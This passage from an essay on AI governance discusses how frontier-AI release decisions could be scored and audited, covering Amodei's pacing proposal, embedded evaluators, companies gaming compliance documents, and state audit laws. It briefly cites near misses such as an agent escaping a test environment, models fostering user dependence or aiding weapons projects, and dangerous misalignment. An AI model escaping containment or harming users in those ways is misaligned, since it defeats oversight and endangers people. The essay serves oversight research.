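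*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlines a law that would go further. Companies would have to assess risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, as well as at release. This would produce records of the kinds of decisions that mattered in the Hugging Face break-in. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. A much more capable model would not be allowed to help build its successors, except in safety work, for an initial 60 to 90 days.

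The most useful part of Amodei's plan for researchers is probably the access it would give outsiders. Government agencies or licensed auditors would test models, and independent evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's. These evaluators could see an options paper before the decision and hear objections that were left out of the minutes. But the proposal is mainly about risks and the pace of development, and a company could comply with it without comparing its alternatives in writing.

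### Gaming and secrecy

A company that knows the seven questions can write documents just to answer them. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz doubts that anyone can specify a risk report that a company could not game. He points out that Anthropic wrote a framework to comply with SB 53 alongside its existing policy, and sees this as one submission for the law and another "for real". OpenAI also published a separate framework matched to the state laws, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026). Separate documents may just reflect different legal and practical needs, but a coder who reads only the legal one could be scoring a process other than the one the company uses to decide on releases.

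Auditors can make the scores harder to game by asking for the papers that executives received and by choosing which internal messages to read. Anyone can write an options paper for show, but it is harder to fake months of messages in which people act on it. Auditors can also ask which test result would have stopped the release, and whether the company decided this before testing.

Researchers could also score releases confidentially for a few years before a regulator uses the results, which would give companies less reason to game the scores during that time. If scores rise after that while bad outcomes stay as common, the scores have probably stopped measuring what they used to. Surgical records already show that a completed checklist can differ greatly from what the team did.

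Secrecy is a harder problem, since some documents contain trade secrets or describe how to defeat a safeguard. Auditors could read these inside the company and publish only the scores, with a short reason for each. Outsiders would then have to trust the auditors, so a second team should rescore a random sample.

Outcomes can be secret too. California and New York both exempt critical incident reports from public-records requests. California's annual summary will combine and anonymise the reports, so researchers could not use it to connect an incident with a particular release. The states could solve this by letting approved researchers match the reports to process scores under a duty of confidentiality.

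Evaluators may also get less access than companies promise. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants embedded evaluators to check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows its stated practices. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to admit such evaluators, but Mowshowitz writes that neither is giving them the full access of an employee, partly to protect intellectual property. Evaluators should therefore publish a list of what they asked for and did not get.

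Managers who expect an auditor to read their messages may also write less down. California protects employees who assess catastrophic risks if they report a serious danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company. The law does not list private evaluators, so an employee who speaks to one may have less protection. This gap is relevant given OpenAI's dispute with the three researchers it dismissed.

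### Few companies, slow harms and competition

Forty releases from five companies provide less evidence than forty unrelated decisions would. If each company supplies eight releases, and both process scores and outcomes correlate at 0.3 within a company, the correction for clustered data used earlier for presidential crises reduces the 40 releases to the equivalent of about 25 unrelated decisions. A link between process scores and outcomes might also reflect some other difference between the companies, such as the skill of their engineers. Comparing each company's careful decisions with its own careless ones would remove the effect of differences that stay the same over time.

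There will be more cases to study. Mondaq cites a projection that about 30 models will exceed the threshold of 10²⁶ operations by 2027, and more than 200 by 2030. Decisions about training and internal use would provide further cases.

Researchers can also count near misses, such as an agent that escapes from a test environment but is stopped before it does any harm. In the invented example, including near misses might raise the number of bad outcomes from 2 to 4 in the group with few defects and from 6 to 12 in the other group. The risk would still be three times as high in the second group, but the p-value would fall from 0.24 to about 0.02.

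Careful companies may notice more of their own near misses and so look worse. Evaluators should look equally hard for near misses at every company, and the study should report them separately from actual harm. A process that prevents small escapes might do nothing to prevent a disaster of a different kind.

Some harms take longer than 180 days to appear. A model might gradually make its users more dependent on it, or help someone begin a weapons project that nobody discovers for years. Researchers can check again after two years, but the company may have replaced the model several times by then, which would make it hard to tell which version was responsible. Researchers can also use early safeguard failures as a partial substitute for measuring later harm. If those failures don't predict later harm, the study will have tested the scoring sheet only against problems that appear quickly.

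A rival's launch may lead a company both to shorten its deliberations and to spend less on safeguards. Shorter deliberation would then predict bad outcomes without causing them. Coders should therefore record whether a rival had recently released a similar model and whether managers fixed the launch date before the tests were finished. They should also record how capable and how new the model is, to allow for differences in difficulty.

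Another worry about competition is that a careful company may delay its model and lose customers to a careless one, leaving the public no safer. This is a good argument against relying on voluntary use of the scoring sheet. Amodei likewise argues that rules should bind all frontier developers, because under self-regulation one company that does not comply could endanger everyone.

### From a board checklist to a legal duty

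A board could start using the seven questions now by asking for the answers before a major launch, along with every objection that executives had overruled. This would require no new law and reveal no secrets, and it could catch simple omissions such as a missing plan for withdrawal. But the people who want to launch would supply the answers, and busy directors might accept them without checking.

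An internal audit team could check whether release decisions meet the criteria. Jonas Schuett, who studies AI governance, argued in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) that such a team should be independent of senior management and report directly to the board. It could identify risk management that exists only on paper, and give whistleblowers somebody to contact. Schuett also acknowledged that internal audit adds friction, that senior managers can capture it, and that it depends on auditors who can recognise bad practice. Its main advantage for research is that auditors could score every decision, including those about launches the company abandons.

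Safety cases address a different question, which is whether a model is safe enough to release. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is similar to a safety case. It divides the argument about dangerous misalignment into numbered claims, such as that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and lists ways in which the analysis might be wrong. Critics can challenge each claim separately. But even an excellent safety case does not show that releasing a model now is better than releasing it in a month, so the company would still need an options paper.

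Outside auditors would be more credible scorers than a company's own staff. Illinois will be the first American state to require annual independent audits, starting in January 2028, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026). The auditors will check whether a company complies with its own safety framework, and the company will publish a redacted summary. A company with an undemanding framework could pass easily, so auditors should also score how it reached its most important decisions.

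The industry group TechNet objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations", as WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports. This concern is fair, and kappa could be used to test it. Two audit firms could score the same twenty decisions without consulting each other. If they disagreed on most of them, it would be unfair to fine a company based on one firm's opinion. New York's new evaluation centre at Binghamton University, which The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes as independent, might be a suitable place to run the trial.

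A legal duty would cover companies that would never volunteer, but it would also give them the strongest reason to write answers that please the examiner. That incentive would be even stronger if a good score protected a company from lawsuits, which Amodei opposes. Legislators could start by requiring companies to answer the seven questions in writing before each major release and to keep the answers for ten years. They could wait to set a pass mark until researchers know whether the scores predict outcomes.
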